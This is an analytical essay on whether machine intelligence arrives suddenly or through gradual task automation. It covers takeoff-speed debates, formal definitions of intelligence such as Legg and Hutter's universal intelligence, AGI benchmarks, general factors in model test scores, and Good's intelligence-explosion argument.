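# Whether machine intelligence arrives suddenly or through the step-by-step automation of tasks

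## What "sudden" and "incremental" mean

One of the oldest aims of artificial intelligence (AI) research is to build a machine that matches people at intellectual work in general. People who expect such a machine picture its arrival as either sudden or incremental. In the sudden picture, programs are useful but narrow until a machine crosses a threshold and becomes generally intelligent, and perhaps aware. In the incremental picture, machines take over tasks that only people could do before, first arithmetic, then chess, then translation, then drafting contracts, and there is no single day on which intelligence arrives.

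The threshold picture owes much to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", as Bookmate reproduces the passage. Good gives no dates or rates there, and the suddenness comes entirely from the idea that machines would repeatedly design better machines.

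The best-known image for the shrinking list is a flood, described by the roboticist Hans Moravec in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He imagined a landscape of human competence, with arithmetic and rote memorisation in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. People are best at what survival long demanded and worst at things far removed from it, which is why skills that feel effortless sit so high. Computing power, the water in this image, had begun to cover the lowlands half a century earlier, when machines started replacing human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and at the going rate it would cover the peaks within another half century. The water might rise everywhere together, like a tide, or in waves that each cover a narrow stretch.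 Either way, people whose work depends on skills at one height would see that work automated rather quickly.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the two views in 2008. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, in which decades of inventions made further inventions possible and there was no single moment when industrialisation happened. Yudkowsky expected AI to go from human-like to vastly superintelligent in somewhere between a few hours and a few years.

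It is hard to judge between the two views partly because people tend to stop counting a task as intelligent once a machine does it, which writers on AI call the AI effect. People hailed the first electronic computers as "giant brains", but almost nobody now sees intelligence in a calculator. Moravec offered two reasons. Computers' obvious stupidity in other areas colours the judgement, and people do arithmetic so laboriously, writing out every step, that the mechanism is in plain view. When the world chess champion Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, he saw in it an "alien intelligence", while the team that built it saw stored openings and endgames, tuned scoring rules and the speed to examine 200 million positions a second. Narrowing the definition is sometimes justified, since a machine's success can reveal that a task needed less general thinking than people had supposed. But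 if people drop every automated task from the definition, machines could master the whole list and observers would still think machine intelligence had not arrived.

### How a model learns, and the words for measuring it

The present argument is mostly about language models. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which start out random. During training, a program feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model outputs a probability for every possible next piece. The program then shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next piece more probable. It repeats this process an enormous number of times.

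This procedure reduces an error called the loss. The loss on one prediction is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right piece, so a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and problems with checkable answers.

A model develops abilities such as long division or French during training because they help it make the predictions or solve the problems it is trained on. Developers don't program these abilities in, and they find out which ones a finished model has by testing it. Scale means the size of the model, the amount of training data and the computation used in training. Loss falls along fairly regular curves as scale increases, but a lower loss doesn't show which new abilities the model has gained, so an ability can surprise even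 its developers.

Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable result, such as drafting a contract clause, and differs somewhat from a benchmark problem. A job is made up of many tasks. The lawyer who drafts the clause also works out what the client is afraid of and whether the deal needs the clause, so a machine may do many of the tasks in a job and still be unable to do the job.

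Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a system that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions differ. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A 1997 definition from writing on international security, which the AI evaluation organisation METR quotes in *AGI*, requires systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Other definitions require the ability to learn new skills efficiently, or every cognitive capability that people have.

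Helen Toner, who works on AI policy, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept. The differences between definitions did not matter when AI was far from meeting any of them. If machines had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to a chimpanzee to a human, they would have met all the definitions at about the same time. But their abilities are uneven, and the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Toner counts serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, in December 2025 and in February 2026, alongside serious claims that it was still a decade or more away. If AGI were a single threshold, people should not disagree this widely about whether machines had crossed it.

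### Four things that could be sudden

A "sudden" arrival can refer to an ability appearing inside one model, the progress of the best systems, the effect on the economy, or awareness. Any one of these could be abrupt even if the others are not.

An emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, and that nobody had predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Many abilities could appear abruptly while the best systems improved smoothly overall, because an average over hundreds of abilities, each appearing at its own scale, is a smooth curve. The best available system could also improve abruptly even if every ability grew steadily with scale. This would happen if one company increased the scale of its models a hundredfold in a single step, which is about how much larger GPT-3 was than its predecessor GPT-2.

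A capability can exist well before it affects the economy. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is deployed in widely used products and when it measurably changes productivity or employment. In American manufacturing, the productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months), so the delay may be shorter for AI. Even so, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on work before 2045 can both be right.

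Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, take this separation further in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*. They observe that people tend to think of AGI like the first atomic bomb, whose builders could not doubt that it worked and whose effect on the world was immediate. They expect neither to be true of AGI. They argue that OpenAI's definition of AGI describes a state of the world rather than a machine, since whether AI outperforms medical researchers depends partly on whether people allow it to run experiments on patients. They accept that self-improving AI might have some abrupt effects, but point out that AGI and self-improvement could each exist without the other.

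An economic jump without a technical one is easier to overlook. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and a part that everything else drives. Suppose that AI produces a thousandth of world output and doubles its contribution every year, while the rest stands still. After five years of steady doubling, total output is about 3% higher, a change statisticians could easily attribute to something else, but after ten years total output has doubled.

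Awareness is the least connected to performance on tasks. The word can mean conscious experience, access to one's own internal states, or knowledge of one's situation. Toner lists AI becoming conscious as a separate milestone from AI that automates its own research and AI as adaptable as people. Loss measures prediction error and a benchmark counts right answers. Neither measures experience, so a machine could begin to have experiences without either number changing. Having experiences also doesn't imply being able to do a person's job, since a mouse presumably has experiences but can't do a clerk's work.

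### Speed and continuity

"Sudden" can also mean either fast or discontinuous. Speed is how much changes in a given time, and continuity is whether the change follows from what came before. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, describes continuity as a measure of surprise, and notes that fast progress can be continuous and slow progress can contain jumps. For example, a technology that improves slowly for thirty years, gains ten years' worth of improvement in one, and then returns to its earlier pace has made slow, discontinuous progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* illustrates fast but continuous change with Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point on its face is barely higher or lower than the point a millimetre away.

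*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as an advance substantially above the extrapolated trend. It measures a discontinuity's size by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. Applying this definition requires choosing a measure of progress and judging how to extend the trend, so the same event can be a discontinuity on one measure and unremarkable on another.

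Chess has a good measure of progress in the Elo rating, because the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the rating of the best program never jumped by more than ten years' progress between 1984 and 2018, and the notable jump, in 2008, was equal to four years' progress. Human players' results against computers changed much less evenly. Andy Jones, quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI, Horses, and Chess Masters* (2026), says that programs improved by 50 points a year, and that a grandmaster would win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 and lose 90% ten years later. These figures do not quite agree. In the Elo formula, a 90% score corresponds to a lead of about 380 points, so the full reversal takes some 760 points, or fifteen years at that pace. The general pattern is still right, because a steady rise in ratings produces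 an S-shaped curve in results, which is flat when either side is far stronger and steep when the two are close.

Yudkowsky's side rests partly on this kind of case. Astral Codex Ten illustrates it with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 results in a minor paper about a benchmark, while the rise from 66 to 200 changes everything in society. Researchers can draw a smooth curve through both years once they find the right measure, but that does little to help people who had to prepare for the second year without it.

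### How fast a "slow takeoff" is

Takeoff usually means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who had taken over the gradualist side of the debate from Hanson, proposed a test based on economic statistics. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. The four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise any takeoff with a one-year doubling would count as slow, because in a growing economy that year also lies inside a four-year interval in which output at least doubles.

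World output now doubles about every 25 years, growing a little under 3% a year. Doubling in four years would take growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year would take 100%. AI as Normal Technology puts average growth during the Industrial Revolution below 3% a year. The world could grow at its ordinary rate, then double its output over four years and double it again in the fifth. That would be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test and a moderate one in Bostrom's terms.

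Failing the test would be even more unusual. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) examines estimates of world output for any doubling with no earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. It reports one such case between 4000 and 3000 BC and a probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, where the records are sparse. The Industrial Revolution was not such a case. Christiano nonetheless put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

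Yudkowsky rejected economic growth as a measure of how suddenly AI would arrive. Christiano had described the opposing view as one in which growth leaps from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. Yudkowsky replied that he mainly expected growth of about 5% a year and then the death of everyone within seconds, with no boom beforehand. He also argued that regulators could keep moderately capable AI, such as self-driving cars, off the market until much stronger AI existed. If so, output would stay flat during the years when Christiano expected rising growth to give a warning.

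Counting tasks avoids some of this trouble. Tom Davidson, in work for the funder Open Philanthropy, measured takeoff from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could perform all of them. Davidson calls the starting point fairly arbitrary, but notes that a few one-off successes like automated driving might account for 5%, and that AI might already be transforming the economy by 50%. The model's central estimate, as Astral Codex Ten reports it, was about three years, with significantly superhuman systems within a year after that. On those numbers, AI takes over tasks one by one, as in the incremental picture, but it gets through the last 80% in about the time it takes to earn a degree.

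## Whether intelligence can be formally defined

Anyone who claims that machine intelligence jumped needs a scale to measure it, and the choice of scale can affect whether progress looks sudden. Suppose that a company releases one system a year and that five systems in a row score 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 on a test. Progress looks steady. On another scale, where the rating doubles with every ten points, the same systems get 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and the last year brings more improvement than the previous three combined. Both scales put the systems in the same order. To choose between them, one would have to know how much ability a point represents, and nobody has shown that a point on an intelligence test represents the same amount of ability at the bottom of the scale as at the top.

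A true break in ability, such as a leap from 20 to 60 with no value in between, is harder to create or remove by changing the scale. Any continuous conversion that keeps the scores in order leaves a gap between those two. Such a conversion can make a gentle slope arbitrarily steep, but it cannot open a gap in an unbroken curve. A pass mark can, because it is not a continuous conversion. If the only values on the scale are "below human level" and "at human level", even the slowest progress from one to the other appears as a leap. Researchers dispute how much of the abruptness in training experiments has this cause. Companies also release models months apart, and researchers cannot distinguish a break from a steep climb with only a handful of scores.

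### Universal intelligence

The most ambitious attempt to measure intelligence on a single scale is *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. They condensed dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers into one: intelligence measures an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically.

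An agent is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is whatever responds to them. The two take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent sends back an action. In one of their examples, the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased will change the guess. Chess fits the same scheme, with a reward for winning. The agent's only goal is to collect reward, so each environment also sets a task. The universal intelligence of an agent is then

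Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), where the sum runs over every environment μ in the set E.

The symbol π stands for the agent, or more exactly for the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a fixed general-purpose computer called the reference machine. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) therefore halves an environment's weight for each extra bit in its shortest program. Υ, a capital upsilon, is the resulting score, which lies between 0 and 1.

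Some weighting is unavoidable, because equal weights on infinitely many environments cannot add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents prefer simple explanations. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers followed by 58, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test.

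The definition ranks simple cases sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score, since it excels in one fairly complex environment and fails in nearly all the others. A crude program that records which actions have brought rewards, and usually repeats them, scores higher. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest score. It considers every computable environment that is consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter did not know where people would fall on the scale, because much of the brain is specialised for processing signals from human senses.

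No computer can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those never stop. Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) attributes the difficulty to this result, known as the halting problem. Legg and Hutter reply that a definition does not have to work as a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. A practical test could run an agent on a large sample of simulated environments and replace K with a computable measure that also counts a program's running time. Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and they concede that the original measure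 is not suitable for evaluating real agents directly.

### The choice of reference machine

The more damaging objection is that the measure depends on the choice of reference machine. A program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. This hardly matters for measuring complexity, because one machine can simulate another by running a fixed interpreter, so switching machines changes any K by at most the interpreter's length. But the weights depend exponentially on K, so a difference of ten bits changes a weight by a factor of about a thousand, which is easily enough to change which agent scores higher.

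An example with three environments shows that the choice of machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. On the first machine, the environments have programs of one, two and three bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent X scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2 in them, and agent Y scores 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8. X's total is 0.45 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.525, and Y's is 0.15 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.45, so X is the more intelligent. On a second machine, the third environment has the one-bit program and the first has the three-bit program. X's total falls to 0.2625 and Y's rises to 0.6375, so Y is now the more intelligent, although the agents are the same and no program's length has changed by more than two bits.

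Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which it scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They design an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows a chosen policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from it. On a machine where this environment has a very short program, it gets nearly all the weight. On some machines, AIXI, supposedly the most intelligent agent possible, scores almost 0 while other agents score almost 1.

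One of their examples bears directly on sudden arrival. They put 99.9% of the weight on an environment in which the first action determines whether the agent gets the maximum reward or none. Every agent in their setting commits to a definite first action, so every agent scores either above 0.999 or below 0.001. If engineers improved a program by small steps, each step would either barely change its score or move it across almost the whole range. The earlier guarantee about continuous conversions does not apply, because this scale weights the environments differently and therefore ranks the agents differently.

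Legg and Hutter had admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. They expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machine was simple. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their own proofs unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule for what counts as natural. One could require that the machine be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but someone would still have to choose the standard machine.

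This objection does not undermine prediction. Hutter's agent, AIXI, builds on Ray Solomonoff's method of predicting a sequence by weighing every computable explanation of it by simplicity. If the sequence follows a definite computable rule, changing the reference machine changes the number of mistakes only by a constant, however long the sequence is. In his thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike concludes that compression and prediction work for any choice of machine, but that AIXI has no such guarantee. This is because a predictor receives the right answer whatever it guessed, which corrects bad initial assumptions, while an agent observes only the consequences of its own actions. If an agent starts out with a strong assumption that an action is disastrous, it may never try that action and discover the mistake.

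The ranking of two agents also holds under any weights when one scores at least as well as the other in every environment included. An agent that scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 in the example would beat both X and Y whatever the weights. This never happens when all computable environments are included, because for any two agents that behave differently, someone can write an environment that rewards the first and punishes the second. It can happen when the comparison is limited to a set of tasks that people care about.

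Researchers at Google DeepMind, including Legg and Hutter, still use the theory. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write that their use of the score "is not literal". They take from it the idea that intelligence lies on a continuum, so they do not need to draw exact thresholds. They describe AGI as a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) as one that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts given ten years to work on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They acknowledge that the choice of reference machine may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one. They also note that universal intelligence rises smoothly with computing power if the algorithms are ideal, but that actual systems may have uneven abilities and improve unevenly.

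That separation limits what the theory can contribute to the debate about suddenness. Intelligence could rise suddenly even if it is measured on a continuous scale, just as temperature can. Leike and Hutter's example also shows that the scale itself depends on the choice of machine. The theory does lend some support to current AI methods, since Genewein and colleagues argue that training a large model to predict text can count as a limited approximation of Solomonoff's method.

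### No free lunch

Some critics hold that general intelligence is mathematically impossible, usually citing the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. One version concerns programs that learn to sort cases into two classes. Averaged over all possible problems of this kind, every such program correctly classifies exactly half of the cases it has not seen.

Suppose, for example, that a program has seen the correct labels for seven pictures out of eight and must guess the last. Two complete labellings fit what it has seen, one with "yes" for the eighth picture and one with "no". If both are equally likely, the seven known labels carry no information about the eighth, so any method of learning from them will guess right only half the time.

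The theorem therefore depends on treating all possible labellings as equally likely, which they are not in our world. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, point out that almost all the labellings in that average are patternless. At most one random string of bits in 512 has a description ten or more bits shorter than the string itself, whereas the data that people actually collect are highly compressible. They used neural networks to compress the labels of ordinary datasets well below the size that patternless labels would need. They also converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and gave them to image-recognition networks, which learned from them even though the tables have no spatial structure. GPT-3 reliably assigned higher probability to number sequences with simple rules, and so did untrained networks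 of the same type.

Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their definition because it does not weight environments equally. The theorems rule out a learner that does well in every conceivable world, but they leave open whether one learner could do well at most problems that arise in this one.

A related argument, from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, is that a system with finite energy has almost none left for each task if it spreads that energy over infinitely many. This would be decisive if each task had to be learned separately, but a model that has learned grammar can use it in both contracts and love letters. The shared structure that Goldblum and colleagues found makes this reuse possible. The resource argument is stronger for narrow tasks where small gains in performance matter, since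 a specialist can devote all its resources to them.

### Skill, learning and lists of abilities

Universal intelligence measures how much reward an agent earns, regardless of how it earns it. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring learning instead. He defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks" (quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues), relative to a system's priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. Priors are what the designers built in, experience is the training the system has had, and the difficulty of generalising is how far the new tasks differ from that training. On this view, if two students get the same mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent. A high benchmark score by itself shows only skill, which a developer can produce with enough training data.

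Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence ignores how much computation an agent uses. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would not be more intelligent than the person merely because its brain is smaller. However, an agent that learns quickly from experience collects more reward and so scores higher under their definition.

The two approaches can give different answers about whether progress was sudden. If a company trains the same kind of model on ten times as much data, its scores may rise sharply in every subject while its efficiency at learning stays the same. A better learning method could have the opposite effect, raising efficiency long before anyone used it to train a large model. Chollet's measure requires quantifying how much a system already knew and how novel a task is, which is hard for a model trained on much of the internet.

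Other researchers define AGI by listing what it must be able to do. "Levels of AGI", published by a group at DeepMind in 2023, compares systems with skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. As Benjamin Todd explains in *Do we already have AGI?*, a system counts as "competent" AGI when it beats the 50th percentile of skilled people, as "expert" at the 90th, and as superintelligent when it beats everyone. The paper's 2025 update still rated AI as "emerging", one level below "competent".

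Percentiles themselves rescale performance and turn steady progress into an S-shaped curve, as happened with people's results against chess programs. Suppose that people's skill at some task follows a bell curve and that a machine improves by one standard deviation a year. If it starts two standard deviations below the average, it beats about 2% of people at first, then 16%, 50%, 84% and 98% in successive years. It goes from "competent" to "expert" in about fifteen months. Its percentile rises by 34 points in each of the two middle years, but by only 14 in the first and the last. The machine would seem to overtake people more suddenly if their skill levels were closer together.

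*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each, and gives AI systems a percentage score against that standard. It takes its list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on human test scores. The ten domains, worth up to 10 points each, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-4 received 8 points for general knowledge and none for on-the-spot reasoning, storing long-term memories, vision or hearing.

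Weighting the domains equally and adding them up are both choices, much like the choice of reference machine. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system with 90% for speed and nothing for long-term memory would earn nine points towards general intelligence, even though it could retain nothing between sessions. One remedy is to take the geometric mean, which multiplies the domain scores instead of adding them, so that a zero in any domain makes the total zero. Suppose developers raise long-term memory from zero to 10% in a system that is perfect in the other nine domains. The averaged score rises from 90% to 91%, while the multiplied score rises from 0% to 79%. The same improvement would look like a minor update on the first measure and like the almost overnight arrival of general intelligence on the second.

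A published scale has not settled the public argument either. On September 6, 2026, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, referring to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus had helped develop the Hendrycks definition, but Forrester complains that he then switched to ten requirements from a bet of his, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence.

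### A general factor in AI test scores

Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed their domains from the study of human minds, and machine abilities may not divide the same way. Several groups have therefore looked for structure in the scores of AI systems. Their method goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In 1904 he noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he attributed this to a general factor, *g*.

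The procedure starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Researchers calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, then find the weighted combination of benchmarks that captures the most variation between models. With five benchmarks, the best combination would account for 100% of the variation if they were all perfectly correlated, and about 20% if they were uncorrelated. Factor analysis, a refinement of this method, separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which applies factor analysis to language models, describes the analogy with human testing as mathematical rather than cognitive.

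The first, or general, factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in human data and usually for more in AI data. Its share was 65.6% for 591 models on 12 tests in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023), 75% for 156 models on 10 benchmarks in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), and almost 70% in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026).

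Other results fit a single factor less well. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models, which they interpret as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Together these account for 82% of the variation. Ilić and Gignac's data did not fit a single factor well either, so they had to add a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. The analysis with the 70% figure also detected up to three factors. These findings are compatible with a strong general factor, which can exist alongside weaker special ones, as it does in people.

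The general factor may also be weakening. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) divided models by release date and examined their scores on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, when developers were mostly making models larger. It accounted for 64% among those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason step by step appeared. These models improved far more at hard mathematics than at recalling facts. But only eight models in the earlier period and four in the later one have complete data, and with four models the first factor must account for at least a third of the variation whatever their scores. The decline is therefore tentative and worth testing on a larger sample.

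Even a strong factor need not reflect a single underlying ability. Among children aged five to fifteen, height, vocabulary and arithmetic skill correlate because all three increase with age. Later AI models are likewise mostly larger, trained on more data and better at everything. Krakauer adds that companies train on overlapping internet text and tune their models to well-known benchmarks. Size accounts for part of the pattern. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor has a correlation of 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count, while model size explains only a quarter of the variation in Ilić and Gignac's general factor.

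Correlations can also arise from overlap between the tests, as the psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued against Spearman in 1916. If there are a hundred small, independent skills and each test draws on sixty of them at random, two tests will share about 36 skills. Their scores will correlate at about 0.6, even though there is no general ability. Ilić and Gignac themselves conclude that "achievement" describes what they measured better than "intelligence" does.

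Whether machine intelligence could arrive suddenly depends more on the cause of the correlation between scores than on the percentage. If a single mechanism produced all the scores, a breakthrough in it would improve every ability at once. If the scores instead rise together because developers keep adding data and computation, a sudden improvement in every ability would require a sudden increase in those inputs. Correlations across finished models cannot distinguish the two cases. Researchers who combine many benchmarks into one index of capability don't need to know the cause, since the index only requires the scores to be correlated.

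### Whether anything is general

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, rejects the idea of general intelligence. In a December 2025 podcast, reported in The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he argued that the term really means human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. In his view, people feel general because they cannot perceive the problems they are unable to think about. He gave the example of chess, which people play poorly because they cannot hold enough positions in memory. Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues extend the point to the world champion Magnus Carlsen, who is good at chess only compared with other people, since an ordinary computer can run a program that beats him easily.

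Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree. He calls a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he holds that brains and today's large AI models come close to this. He also used the chess example to support his own view, pointing out that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

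Goldfeder and colleagues answer that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because under real limits people handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems". This is true as a count, but not very troubling, because most possible rules have no pattern and nobody is worse off for failing to learn them. A rule that assigns an arbitrary yes or no to every combination of fifty yes-or-no inputs, for example, needs a table of about a quadrillion entries. Chess is better evidence, because its rules fit on a page and people still play it badly by a machine's standards. Human brains are evidently a poor fit for some well-structured problems.

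Hassabis's criterion is too easy to meet. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable given enough time and memory, and nobody thinks it was generally intelligent. People stand out for how much they learn in a lifetime with the brains they have. LeCun and Hassabis are closer on this than their language suggests, since both admire the human capacity to pick up new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also fill gaps where people are incapable. They want to measure it by how quickly a system adapts to new tasks, much as Chollet does. Someone would still have to decide which tasks are important.

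In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI by whether they refer to a system's effects on the world, its inner workings or its behaviour in tests, and they argue that each kind has a fatal flaw. Effects become visible only after years of adoption, so a definition based on them is no use as an advance warning. Inner workings are hard to observe, and developers have repeatedly built systems that pass a behavioural test such as Turing's without the humanlike understanding it was supposed to reveal. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage companies to improve the scores without making anything more useful. When OpenAI released its o3 model in 2025, some commentators saw AGI and others saw a marginal improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor guess that these people had different lines of work in mind, and that the gap between a general ability and a useful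 product varies enormously between lines of work. They conclude that no capability threshold has special significance, and that an announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act.

They may be right about thresholds, but it doesn't follow that intelligence is a useless idea. Size is also vague. A giraffe is taller than an elephant but lighter, and no formula says how many kilograms make up for a metre of height. Yet both animals are larger than a mouse on any reasonable measure, and a zookeeper can sensibly ask for a larger enclosure. Comparisons of intelligence work similarly. There may be no answer to whether a system that proves theorems but forgets yesterday's conversation is more intelligent than a careful office clerk, but GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-2 on practically any list of tasks.

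A quantity can jump even if it is vaguely defined. When a city annexes its suburbs, its population and area may double overnight, but the number of people living within an hour of the town hall stays the same. Whether the city suddenly grew depends on the measure. If an earthquake destroys half of the city, the measures agree. Similarly, a sudden rise in machine intelligence would be clear if it appeared in learning speed, in the range of tasks and in test scores under any sensible weights. Anyone who claims a sudden rise based on only one of these measures needs to say which one.

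## The theory that AI improving AI leads to a sudden rise

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) quotes the two sentences in which Good argued for an intelligence explosion. Good's argument has the following steps.

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines.
2. It could therefore design better machines than people can.
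3. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy. (Good leaves this step unstated.)
4. Machine intelligence would therefore rise explosively and leave human intelligence far behind.

The first two steps hold up fairly well. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a machine that is better than people at design could presumably build one better than itself, and its successor could do the same. But this shows only that improvement would continue. Suppose the first machine has an ability of 100 and later designs add 50, 25, 12.5 and so on. Each machine is better than the one before, but none reaches 200.

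Good's argument therefore depends on the third step. Each improvement makes the designer more able, but it also uses up an idea that was easier to find than those that remain. The third step holds if the gain in ability at least makes up for the remaining ideas being harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Good's conclusion may fail if ideas become harder to find, or if a scarce input slows the self-improvement loop.

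### A few insights or many small improvements

In his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Eliezer Yudkowsky also argued that AI could improve suddenly without repeated redesign, because general intelligence may rest on a few deep insights into how to build a mind. If so, a project's program would be of little use until the project found the last insight, after which the program could learn almost anything. Its ability would jump even if the research had been slow and steady, much as, in Yudkowsky's view, modest changes to the brain had enormous effects in human evolution.

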